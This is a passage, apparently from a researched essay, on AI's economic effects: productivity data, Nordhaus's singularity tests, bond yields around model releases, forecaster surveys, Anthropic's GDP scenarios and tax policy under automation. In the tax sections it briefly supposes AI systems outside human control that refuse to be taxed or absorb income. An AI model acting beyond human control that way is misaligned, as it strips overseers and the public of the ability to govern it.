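Productivity has also grown faster. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures for nonfarm businesses, whose output rose at an annual rate of 3.7% in the third quarter while hours worked rose by only 0.1%. Their output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives a similar figure for the latest twelve months. BLS may well raise the third-quarter figure, because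 it predates BEA's upward revision to GDP.

AI can't explain all of this improvement. The faster period starts about three years before the release of ChatGPT and includes the pandemic, when employment and output moved in unusual ways. The 2.2% rate is also no higher than the labour productivity growth that Jones and Tonetti found for American private business since 1950. Recent growth therefore looks more like a return to the long-run average than the start of an acceleration.

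### Building AI and producing things with it

Building a data centre adds to GDP, even if the centre later does no useful work. An investment boom is therefore evidence of what companies expect from AI, not of what AI produces. For several years, spending on AI could raise GDP more than AI's output does. If investment then fell, GDP growth could slow just as AI became more useful.

A household's chatbot subscription counts directly in GDP as consumption. When a law firm buys the same subscription, it is an input to the firm's legal services, so GDP rises only if the firm sells more or better services. If the firm uses AI to do the same work with fewer people, GDP rises when those people produce something elsewhere.

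GDP hardly counts free services. If a free chatbot replaces a $300 tax adviser, the household gets the same help, but GDP falls by $300 until the household spends the money on something else. Trammell describes a project in which researchers ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up such products. He argues that this could correct for free services, but not for the way GDP depends on the path an economy has taken.

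Statisticians count software that a company writes for its own use as investment and value it at what it cost to write. If programmers on the same pay produce twice as much code with AI, the gain will not appear in real GDP at first unless the price index for software falls.

More code may not mean much more useful software. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. If the two increases came from the same programmers, coding activity per release more than doubled. The extra work may have been held up in testing and review, or gone into programs that few people wanted. GDP depends mainly on people using the product, so it would show a much smaller effect than a count of lines of code.

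### Nordhaus's tests, updated

Nordhaus looked for early signs of his supply-side singularity, with information capital, meaning computers and software, as the capital that replaces labour.

In Nordhaus's example, the elasticity is 1.25, capital becomes 10% more productive each year and the workforce stays the same size. After about 70 years, growth is too high to fit on his chart. Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but by year 80 their wages are rising by 200% a year. His threshold for a singularity is growth above 20% a year, lower than the 30% for explosive growth. Growth in the model passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches about 80%.

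He uses six tests to check whether the US economy is on such a path. The table gives his results, which use data up to about 2015, and what newer figures show.

| Sign of an approaching acceleration | Nordhaus's result | Newer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above one | Ambiguous, close to one | Probably no higher than one |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | Up from 1.5% to 2.2% a year for output per hour |
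| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, slowly | Yes, as labour's share is at a record low |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No | Investment is strong, but a few quarters cannot establish a trend |
| Information capital is a growing share of all capital | Yes, slowly | Probably, as investment in it is growing unusually fast |
| Unmeasured gains from computers are raising productivity in other industries | No | No clear sign, and manufacturing productivity grew at a rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026 |

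Results on the productivity test have improved since Nordhaus wrote, but the recent figures aren't quite comparable with his. He used total factor productivity, which excludes gains from giving workers more equipment. The recent figures are for output per hour, which includes those gains, so a boom in data centres could raise it even if technology did not improve.

The third test, capital's share of output, is easier to update. The Tribune reports that labour received 53.0% of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, which leaves 47% for everything else. Nordhaus estimated that capital's share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that rate, it would take another 70 years to reach 80%, in about 2096. A decade of new data has therefore barely changed his projection of 2100, give or take 20 years.

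The 47% includes depreciation, mineral royalties and the earnings of people who run their own businesses, as well as income from machines. Some analysts whom Nordhaus cites think that measurement errors and housing account for much of the earlier rise. And since labour's share began falling long before companies used modern AI, its record low is weak evidence of AI's effects. Over the past year, though, output per hour rose by 2.1% and hourly pay after inflation by only 1.0%, which is the pattern to expect if machines were replacing labour.

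In the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson counts four of the six predictions as rejected. Nordhaus calls one of these four ambiguous. On the newer data, the productivity result is no longer clearly negative, but none of the six results suggests that growth of 20% a year is close.

The tests are best at detecting a gradual approach to explosive growth. Nordhaus assumes that the elasticity is already above one and stays constant, so capital's share should rise slowly for decades. If AI instead became able to do most jobs within a few years, the elasticity itself would rise, and a trend estimated beforehand would give almost no warning. He did distinguish machines that assist people from machines that replace them, noting that labour productivity doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two but becomes infinite when it needs none.

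### What slow growth can show

Ordinary growth in 2026 is good evidence that AI cannot yet replace workers cheaply across the whole economy. If it could, companies would have a strong reason to build machine workers as fast as possible, and output per hour would be rising much faster than 2.2% a year. Ordinary growth is also some evidence that companies take time to turn new AI abilities into products, as the study of coding suggests.

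A small effect of AI on GDP provides little evidence about an economy with full automation. In the example with computing and nursing, a hundredfold increase in computing raised GDP by only 11% when the elasticity was 0.5. If machines then became able to do nursing, and nursing output also rose a hundredfold, GDP would reach 100 times its starting level. Nearly all of the increase would come from the second step, so extrapolating from the first would miss it.

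Even after full automation, GDP could grow slowly for two different reasons. Robots might be expensive or slow to build, in which case physical output would also grow slowly. Or physical output might be exploding while people spent their money on whatever was still scarce, as in Trammell's examples. GDP alone could not distinguish these cases, but physical measures such as electricity generation, tonnes of steel and the number of working robots could, because they count output regardless of its price.

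## What bond markets, forecasters and AI companies expect

Bond prices depend on what investors expect over the next few decades, so they could in principle give early warning of explosive growth, whereas GDP figures describe what has already happened. Economists, forecasters and AI companies have also published projections, mostly for 2030.

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 2040 has little reason to save. To put aside a thousand dollars, she might give up a holiday now for something she would barely notice later. If most people felt this way, they would save less and borrow more, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract lenders. Companies would also compete for the same money. If a robot earned back half its price every year, few people who could buy one would lend to the government at 3%.

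What matters here is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. Turning round the formula that Binder used for consumption gives

r = ρ + θg

where r is now the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and ρ and θ again stand for impatience and the fading appeal of extra consumption. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% a year implies an interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% implies 31%.

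Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that fear of extinction also raises real interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. High real rates could therefore mean that investors expect either explosive growth or extinction, while low rates would be evidence that they expect neither. Share prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate that investors use to discount those profits, and extinction would make shares worthless.

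Chow and colleagues test the link between growth and interest rates with government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, higher real yields have tended to come before faster GDP growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. The evidence is thin because the American data run only from 1999 to 2022, which leaves four starting years for a 20-year comparison. They find a similar link when they use inflation forecasts from 89 countries or look at how interest rates respond to valuable new patents, but none of the data include growth close to 30%.

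In the forum post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

### How large the signal would be

The signal is weaker than the formula suggests if investors are unsure what will happen. A bond's price depends on how much its payment will be worth to its owner, averaged over the possible outcomes. Suppose investors see a 50% chance that, by the time a 30-year bond matures, they will be dead or so rich that the money means nothing to them. The bond is then worth half as much to them, which, spread over 30 years, raises its annual yield by only 2.3 percentage points.

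| Chance of extreme wealth or extinction within 30 years | Increase in the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

The yield without AI is also unclear. With 2% growth and ρ at 1%, the formula gives 3% if θ is 1 and 5% if θ is 2, and Binder reports estimates across that range. The difference of two percentage points is about as large as the effect of a 50% chance of explosive growth.

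So a real yield of 2% or 3% on 30-year Treasury bonds in late 2026 would be hard to reconcile with near-certainty that growth will explode by 2040, but much easier to reconcile with a one-in-four chance, which most economists would consider very high.

### What bonds did when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, study changes in yields rather than their level, using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell after the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields should have risen if investors thought each release brought explosive growth closer.

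The declines were concentrated around releases that made forecasters on the website Metaculus expect general AI sooner. They remained when Andrews and Farboodi excluded up to three releases or controlled for other economic news, but were not always statistically significant.

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Either would be a strange response to good news about AI. Thirty such declines in yields would add up to three percentage points, but Treasury yields did not fall nearly that much over the period. Either the effect must have faded after the six weeks, or other news must have pushed yields back up.

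One possible explanation is that bond buyers expect AI to make the economy richer without making them richer. A worker who thinks AI will take her job might save more and choose safe investments. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises a model of this kind by the economist Caleb Maresca. In it, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%, so high returns are available only to people willing and able to take the risk.

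Andrews and Farboodi mention other possible explanations. AI profits might go mainly to wealthy households that save a lot, or faster growth might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* argues that AI could lower real rates for some years by increasing cautious saving and improving public finances, even if it raises growth later. PIMCO has an interest in that conclusion because it manages bond funds, which gain value when yields fall.

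Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that bond yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their owners can run, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This could mean that investors care who receives the gains from AI, but there are other possible explanations.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) disputes the original inference, arguing that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI only produced more of today's goods, an extra dollar would matter less in the future. If it produced something people badly want and can't buy today, such as extra decades of healthy life, an extra dollar might matter more, and people would have good reason to save.

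Bond markets therefore give some evidence that few investors are confident that explosive growth will come and that they will share in it, but they can't show that investors think such growth is unlikely. By contrast, Andrews and Farboodi cite a model by Wachter and Wachter in which technology companies' enormous spending on AI implies high expected GDP growth, with a lot of uncertainty.

### What economists and forecasters predicted

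Bond yields reflect both how good investors expect AI to get and what they expect it to do to the economy, but a survey can measure each belief separately. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about both between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average to complete. About 3% of the experts they invited finished it, and only two of the economists came from their list of well-known names.

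Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios describing what AI could do by 2030.

- **Slow:** AI is a useful assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and writes books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Robots can assist in any home or factory.

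AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. The economists gave the moderate scenario a probability of 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly US GDP growth, with the two kinds of AI specialist combined.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
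| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No median forecast comes near 30% growth. Even in the rapid scenario, the typical AI specialist gave only a 10% chance to growth above 9.3% in the late 2040s. Some respondents forecast more than 10%, but Karger and colleagues cap the pooled distributions at that level, so the distributions don't show how much probability anyone gave to explosive growth.

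The economists' most common reason for expecting ordinary growth alongside remarkable AI was slow adoption. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI would be able to do, and that regulation or social norms might delay its use. Like Jones, the economists pointed to how slowly electricity and computers spread. They also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. In the rapid scenario they expected only 55% of adults to be working or looking for work by 2050, compared with 62% now, which would reduce the output from human labour.

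Slow adoption explains the forecasts for 2025–2029 well but those for 2045–2049 less well, because by then machines that cost no more than human workers would have been available for most jobs for at least 15 years.

Weak links could account for much of the remainder. The rapid scenario, as Karger and colleagues summarise it, covers most tasks but not all. At the elasticity Jones and Tonetti prefer, even unlimited automation of 90% of the economy would multiply output by only 2.7, which would add about 5% a year if spread over 20 years. A respondent who expected somewhat less automation, or more delay, could reach the survey's figures without making a mistake.

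Karger and colleagues find that the experts disagreed more about the economic effects of capable AI than about how fast AI would improve, so better AI tests alone would do little to settle the disagreement. The experts might agree more if asked about an economy where machines do every task, because the growth models give much more similar results for that case.

### From a tenth of a point to 30% a year

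The survey's forecasts are slightly above most official and private ones. Karger and colleagues list nine other projections for the late 2020s. Eight are between 1.9% and 2.1% a year, including those of the Federal Reserve, the International Monetary Fund and Goldman Sachs. The ninth, from the White House budget office, is 2.8%. The two projections for the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%.

Predictions of how much AI itself will add vary far more. Acemoglu's estimate is among the lowest, at about 0.07 percentage points a year, because he thinks most of the tasks open to AI are worth little or are too hard to automate reliably. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will take over by the average cost saving on each. For example, if AI took over tasks worth 5% of GDP within ten years and did them 15% more cheaply, productivity would rise by 0.75% in total, or less than 0.1% a year.

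*Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Environmental Quality through Technical Change* (2024) and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collect several other forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the highest of these.

| Who, and when | Prediction | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Productivity growth 0.07 points a year higher | Adoption he considers realistic in the near term |
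| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | US GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 | Almost no lasting effect on the growth rate |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | World GDP 7% higher after ten years | Wide use of generative AI |
| OECD, 2025 | Labour productivity growth 0.4 to 1.3 points a year higher for ten years | A country where many jobs are exposed to AI |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | GDP doubles in ten years, or about 7% a year | AGI |
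| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Growth of 30% a year or more by about 2030 | An intelligence explosion |

Acemoglu and Aschenbrenner could both be right about the cases they describe, since Acemoglu describes software that helps with a small share of tasks and Aschenbrenner describes machines that can do nearly everything. Acemoglu's case looks outdated given what AI can now do, but robots lag so far behind software that the date Aschenbrenner predicts looks doubtful.

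AI company leaders tend to predict upheaval. Karger and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, as suggesting that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, and Sam Altman of OpenAI as predicting that whole classes of jobs will disappear while society becomes far richer. Neither statement includes a growth rate. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects growth of about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, in which case growth figures would not show the danger beforehand.

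### Anthropic's $44 trillion scenario

On 17 October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told finance officials in Bangkok that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. He admitted that this "sounds very outlandish", according to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), which relays a Reuters story. He made the figure conditional on AI spreading through the economy in the coming year, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*.

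The number comes from the most extreme of three scenarios in Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic. They say the scenarios are not predictions, and they don't assign probabilities to them.

| Scenario for 2030 | US GDP | Growth rate | Labour share | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 2.4% | 59% | 3.9% |
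| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 5.4% | 56% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 15.4% | 45% | 11.9% |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the interactive version of the scenarios, gives the dollar figures in real terms, at 2025 prices. With inflation of 2% a year, $44.4 trillion would be roughly $49 trillion in 2030 prices. The working paper puts GDP in the extreme scenario 40% above its mid-2026 level at the start of 2030, three and a half years later. That is an average of about 10% a year, or about 9% if counted as four full years. Growth speeds up over the period and reaches 15.4% at the end, about half the threshold for explosive growth.

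That outcome requires AI to affect 30% of all tasks by 2030, or about half of today's cognitive work. AI also has to more than double productivity on those tasks, replace people in 90% of the cases where firms use it, and create no new tasks for people to do. Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, stresses adoption. He told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI will have no economic impact "if the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it".

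The extreme scenario also requires a lot of new capital. Productivity is only 13% higher than in an economy without AI, and most of the remaining gain in GDP comes from a capital stock that is 56% larger. If the US started with the $70 trillion of capital that Erdil and Besiroglu assume, that increase would take very roughly $13 trillion of net investment a year, more than a third of GDP and several times today's level. When Korinek and colleagues make capital harder to expand, the gain in GDP falls from 32% to 21%.

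The model's interest rates don't fit the argument of Chow and colleagues either. The net return to capital rises only from 6.5% to 8.3%. The formula for real rates would put it well above 15% if people expected such growth to continue. Korinek and colleagues say their model does not yet link the return to capital to growth, and that adding this link could raise the return substantially.

In other respects the scenario may be too cautious. It leaves out advances in robotics, and it allows AI research to speed up growth only slightly because physical tasks hold research back. More than one outside reviewer thought Anthropic might be underestimating this effect. Others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

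Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it, and how much time it would save. From these answers, the model predicted median GDP growth of 5.3% in 2030. But when Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly about growth, they expected 2.4%. The samples and questions differ, but the gap suggests that people who expect capable AI don't automatically expect the growth that an economic model would predict from it. They may be overlooking something or allowing for obstacles that the model omits.

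Anthropic sells the technology in question, and talk of a $44 trillion economy could help it attract customers and investors. Its assumptions are therefore worth checking, which is easy because Anthropic published them. Its commercial interest is weaker grounds for dismissing the whole exercise, since a company that wanted only to advertise probably wouldn't give so much space to 12% unemployment or include a scenario where its product has little more effect than the internet did.

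By 2030 we will know which of these forecasts was closest, but that will not settle what full automation would do. Growth of 3% that year would refute Aschenbrenner's date and rule out Anthropic's extreme scenario. We would learn little from it about Binder's self-building factories, which need robots that can do every physical job. We would learn more from growth of 15%, because it would mean that weak links had held the economy back far less than Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation implies, even while people were still doing most of the physical work.

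## Wages, taxes and ownership when labour earns little

Most people in rich countries live on wages or on payments funded by other people's wages. Governments also depend on wages. Taxes on labour raise about half of tax revenue in the European Union. In the US, income and payroll taxes supply roughly four-fifths of federal revenue, although the income tax also falls on dividends, interest and capital gains. If machines did nearly all the work and their owners received nearly all the income, a country could become many times richer while its government and most of its people ran short of money.

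Other institutions are built on the same assumption. Most state pension systems pay retirees from current workers' contributions. Unemployment insurance depends on most people having jobs and on the unemployed soon finding work. Banks lend for 25 or 30 years against a borrower's expected salary. Unions can bargain because employers lose output when union members stop work. In Restrepo's model, however, half of all workers could eventually quit with hardly any loss of output.

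### Ten times the output, half the wages

Suppose output grows tenfold while the labour share falls from 60% to 3%, and the government taxes wages at 40% and nothing else.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Other income | 40 | 970 |
| Tax revenue | 24 | 12 |
| Tax revenue as a share of output | 24% | 1.2% |

The government has half as much money as before, in an economy ten times as large. Keeping pensions at their old level would take twice the share of its budget. Wages might not fall this far. If Restrepo is right that total wages cannot fall below their old level, revenue would stay at 24, but that would be only 2.4% of output.

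The labour share can also hide large differences in pay between workers. In the Forethought essay, Trammell notes that a few top entertainers might earn most of the remaining labour income, so typical wages would fall much further than the average wage.

A tax of only 1.2% on the other income would replace the lost revenue, and a tax of 3.1% would also restore workers' take-home pay. But it would be hard to collect the tax, and to do so in time.

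Raising the tax on wages would not work for long. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a labour tax can raise as a share of output:

maximum revenue = s/(1 + εs)

where s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when a tax takes more of their pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, but only 3% when it is 3%. Tax revenue in the US is now about 25% of GDP.

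Government budgets could come under strain long before that. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the EU, where most countries tax labour more heavily than capital. If labour were taxed at 40% and capital at 20%, every percentage point of national income that moved from workers to owners would reduce tax revenue by 0.2% of national income.

In the main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in private business and 2.5% in public services, and output rises by 12%. The deficit before interest payments still grows by nearly 1% of output. People want more health care and education as they get richer, so spending on services grows as fast as output, but tax revenue grows more slowly.

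Holding public services at their present level would instead shrink the deficit by 1.5% of output. Services could grow by 7.3% without adding to the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%. Bastani and colleagues assume that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. Tying them to prices or wages could close the gap, but pensioners would then fall further and further behind. The model does not include any rise in unemployment, which would increase the deficit.

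### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes, such as value-added tax, as labour's share falls. People who live off capital pay these taxes whenever they spend, and a constant rate does not discourage saving. With a 25% consumption tax, someone with $125 can buy goods worth $100 today. If she invests the money and doubles it, she can later buy goods worth $200, still twice as much. A 50% tax on her investment profit would halve her gain from waiting.

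Raising all current US tax revenue through a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%, because consumption is about two-thirds of income. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, thinks the change would be less radical than they suggest. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax, and the US income tax exempts so much saving that it resembles a consumption tax for most households.

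Explosive growth would make this harder, because an economy growing that fast reinvests much of its output. If consumption fell to 20% of GDP, a consumption tax would need a rate of 125% to raise 25% of GDP. At such rates, many people would evade the tax or do more for themselves at home. But a government might not need a quarter of a much larger GDP, especially if machines also made public services cheap.

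Korinek and Lockwood also consider an economy where AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, reinvest nearly all the output. A consumption tax would then miss most of it, so they would tax the capital itself. Taxing more now leaves less capital to grow, which they compare to harvesting a growing tree. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax each year is about 4% of the capital, the rate at which people discount the future. In a version where the benefit of extra consumption falls faster as people consume more, the best tax is about 11% if the capital would otherwise grow by 20% a year, and about 31% if it would double every year. The rate rises with growth because people who will soon be much richer gain more from spending some of the money now.

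Weinzierl asks why AI systems outside human control would let anyone tax them. The model can't be used to answer this question because it assumes governments can still enforce tax laws.

### Who would own the machines

A consumption tax could pay for public services while a few people still owned nearly all the machines. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel revisit the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to become more concentrated from one generation to the next. They think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right once machines can replace labour.

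The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth, and all wealth earned the same rate of return, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

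The actual result could be more unequal, because companies would own most of the machines. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by American households, and the poorer half own 1%. Homes make up about half of that poorer group's wealth, and robot factories would not use ordinary houses.

Inequality could keep growing if labour earns little. When rich people accumulate capital today, returns fall and wages rise, which limits the gap. Without this effect, differences in saving compound. If two families start with equal wealth, and one reinvests all its returns while the other reinvests half, the first will be 1.6 times as rich as the second after 20 years if capital earns 5% a year, and nearly 12 times as rich if it earns 30%.

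Rich investors also tend to earn higher returns, partly because they can invest in private companies that are closed to most people. These companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

Trammell and Patel expect inequality between countries to last as well. Poor countries have been catching up by importing equipment for workers who had little of it, and full automation would remove that advantage.

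They conclude that a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily, because people care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they will spend themselves, so the tax would do less to discourage saving. In a later note, they accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would not slow growth. But ownership would still become more concentrated.

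### Whether taxing capital would hurt workers

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both the forecast and the remedy. The labour share falls to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people or if capital keeps accumulating forever. Capital can accumulate forever only if its return always covers depreciation and rewards people for saving. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, capital has to earn 33% before depreciation, however much capital already exists.

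Albrecht is right that this is a demanding condition, but a labour share of 20% would already be too low for today's tax systems. His more important objection is that the remedy, taxing capital income, would reduce wages. If savers insist on earning 5% after tax and the government takes half of all capital income, investors will pay only for machines that earn at least 10% before tax. Firms will then build fewer machines, so workers will have less equipment and their wages will fall. An agreement between countries would stop capital from moving abroad, but it would not stop people from saving less.

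This is a good argument against heavy capital taxes as long as workers depend on machines to be productive, which could be decades. It gets weaker once machines do all the essential work, because wages in Restrepo's model then no longer depend on how much computing exists, so a capital tax would slow growth without lowering wages. Albrecht's calculation also covers only wages, not the payments the tax could fund.

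Weinzierl offers another defence of capital taxes. Most countries tax dividends, profits and capital gains, although standard theory advises against it. He thinks these taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, and that this could far outweigh the lost efficiency. The need for such taxes would be greater if the owners of AI had become enormously rich.

### Capital that can leave

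Capital moves between countries more easily than people do, which is probably the main reason governments tax it less than labour. Trammell and Patel expect automation to make capital even more mobile. Robot factories would not need skilled workers nearby, as today's factories do, so they could operate almost anywhere, perhaps even at sea or in space.

Fast growth would also speed up the move, since investors can shift their capital by building their next factory elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its taxes, so she puts all her new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, she will have twice as much in the low-tax country after about eight years. If it earns 100%, this takes about seven months. Her old equipment would not keep her in the high-tax country for long either. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose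 30% of their value a year, so unreplaced chips would lose about half their value in two years.

Large countries can put pressure on tax havens today because the havens' own economies are small. The US got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America. If capital alone determined the size of an economy, a haven that attracted enough of it could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Power stations, mines and ports would tie investors down somewhat, but probably not enough to let one country tax far more heavily than its neighbours.

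Countries whose machines belong to foreigners would have even less to tax. In the model of Bastani and colleagues, foreign ownership can increase the deficit even if the government freezes public services, because the owners spend their income abroad and may pay tax on it there too. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that it makes no difference to the people of such a country whether the income goes to foreign owners or to AI systems that nobody controls.

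Land cannot be moved abroad to avoid a tax, and taxing it does not reduce the supply. But Trammell and Patel put the income from natural resources at no more than about 5% of total income. Nobody would want to own land taxed at more than it earns, and even a 100% tax on this income would raise only about a fifth of current US revenue as a share of GDP. Taxing the value of city locations would add something, and land's share of income might rise a lot if robot factories and solar panels covered much of the planet. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax radio spectrum, satellite orbits and monopoly profits on the same principle. Monopoly profits in AI could be large, but they are hard to separate from the reward for taking a risk.

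### Taxes on robots and computing

A tax on robots or computing power raises the cost of the machines that produce the extra income from automation. Korinek and Lockwood would keep such taxes mostly for a later stage, when AI systems own or absorb much of the economy. Until then, they would tax the AI services that households buy and exempt those that businesses use to make other things.

One version is a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. *Position* (2026) argues for research on token taxes and proposes a three-stage audit system to enforce them. A company could presumably reduce its tax by fitting more text into each token.

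Robots are also difficult to define. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes doubts in earlier work about whether governments could define, administer or justify a robot tax. A dishwasher, a self-driving lorry and a spreadsheet all save labour, so lawmakers would have to decide which of them count as robots.

A tax on AI might still be worthwhile to protect workers temporarily. According to *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), it becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones, which could happen soon. Korinek and Lockwood expect attempts to steer technology in workers' favour to become ineffective once labour has lost most of its value.

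### Public funds and universal payments

A government could own machines itself instead of taxing their owners. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments buy shares in AI companies through sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. The returns would be modest if AI disappointed and would probably be large if it replaced most labour, so the fund would pay most when wage taxes raised little. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* also mentions a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for companies to pay tax in shares, so governments would not have to buy them at boom prices.

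Even a large fund would have limited money to spend while the economy was growing explosively. Suppose capital earns 35% a year after depreciation and the economy grows by 30%. To keep its share of all capital, the fund must also grow by 30%, which leaves only a seventh of its income to spend. A fund that owned a quarter of all capital could then spend about 3.5% of national income a year. If it spent more, its share of capital would shrink.

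Oil and mineral wealth is the closest precedent. Norway has put its surplus oil revenue into a fund worth around $2 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each resident. Its governments aim to spend only the fund's expected real return, about 3% a year. Alaska saves part of its mineral royalties and pays every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Britain never set up a national fund for its North Sea oil and spent the revenue as it arrived. Venezuela set one up in 1998 but had largely emptied it within five years, so it had little saved when the oil price later collapsed.

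These cases suggest that a fund helps only if governments leave it alone. Norway was already a stable democracy with an effective civil service when it found oil, which may explain its success better than the fund does. Since 2016, Alaska's legislature has paid smaller dividends than the original formula implied, because it wanted the money for the state budget.

Norway's example would be hard to copy with AI. Norway can tax oil profits at 78% because the oil is under its own seabed, while companies can put data centres in other countries. Much of an oil field's income is also surplus over the cost of extracting the oil, whereas AI companies need part of their income to build more machines. Norway bought its shares from willing sellers abroad, which the world as a whole cannot do. Most Norwegians also still live on wages, which their government taxes.

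Governments could also give people money or shares. A universal basic income of $20,000 a year for about 265 million American adults would cost $5.3 trillion. That is 18% of a $29 trillion economy, but less than 2% of one ten times as large. Universal basic capital would instead give everyone a stake in the machines. People might sell their stakes and be left with nothing, so Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how quickly people could spend them. A basic income avoids that problem but depends on governments continuing to pay it.

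Growiec and colleagues expect the share of income going to computers and robots to rise towards 100%, because these will be the slowest-growing inputs that production still needs. They therefore favour either basic capital or a basic income that rises with capital income and is funded by taxes on it. Weinzierl doubts that a basic income would help societies adjust to life without jobs. He would rather subsidise work, including work that people find meaningful but nobody pays for today. Korinek and Lockwood respond to such proposals by arguing that tying payments to work makes sense only if people overlook some benefits of work, such as social contact or structure in their day, when they decide whether to work.

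### The years in between

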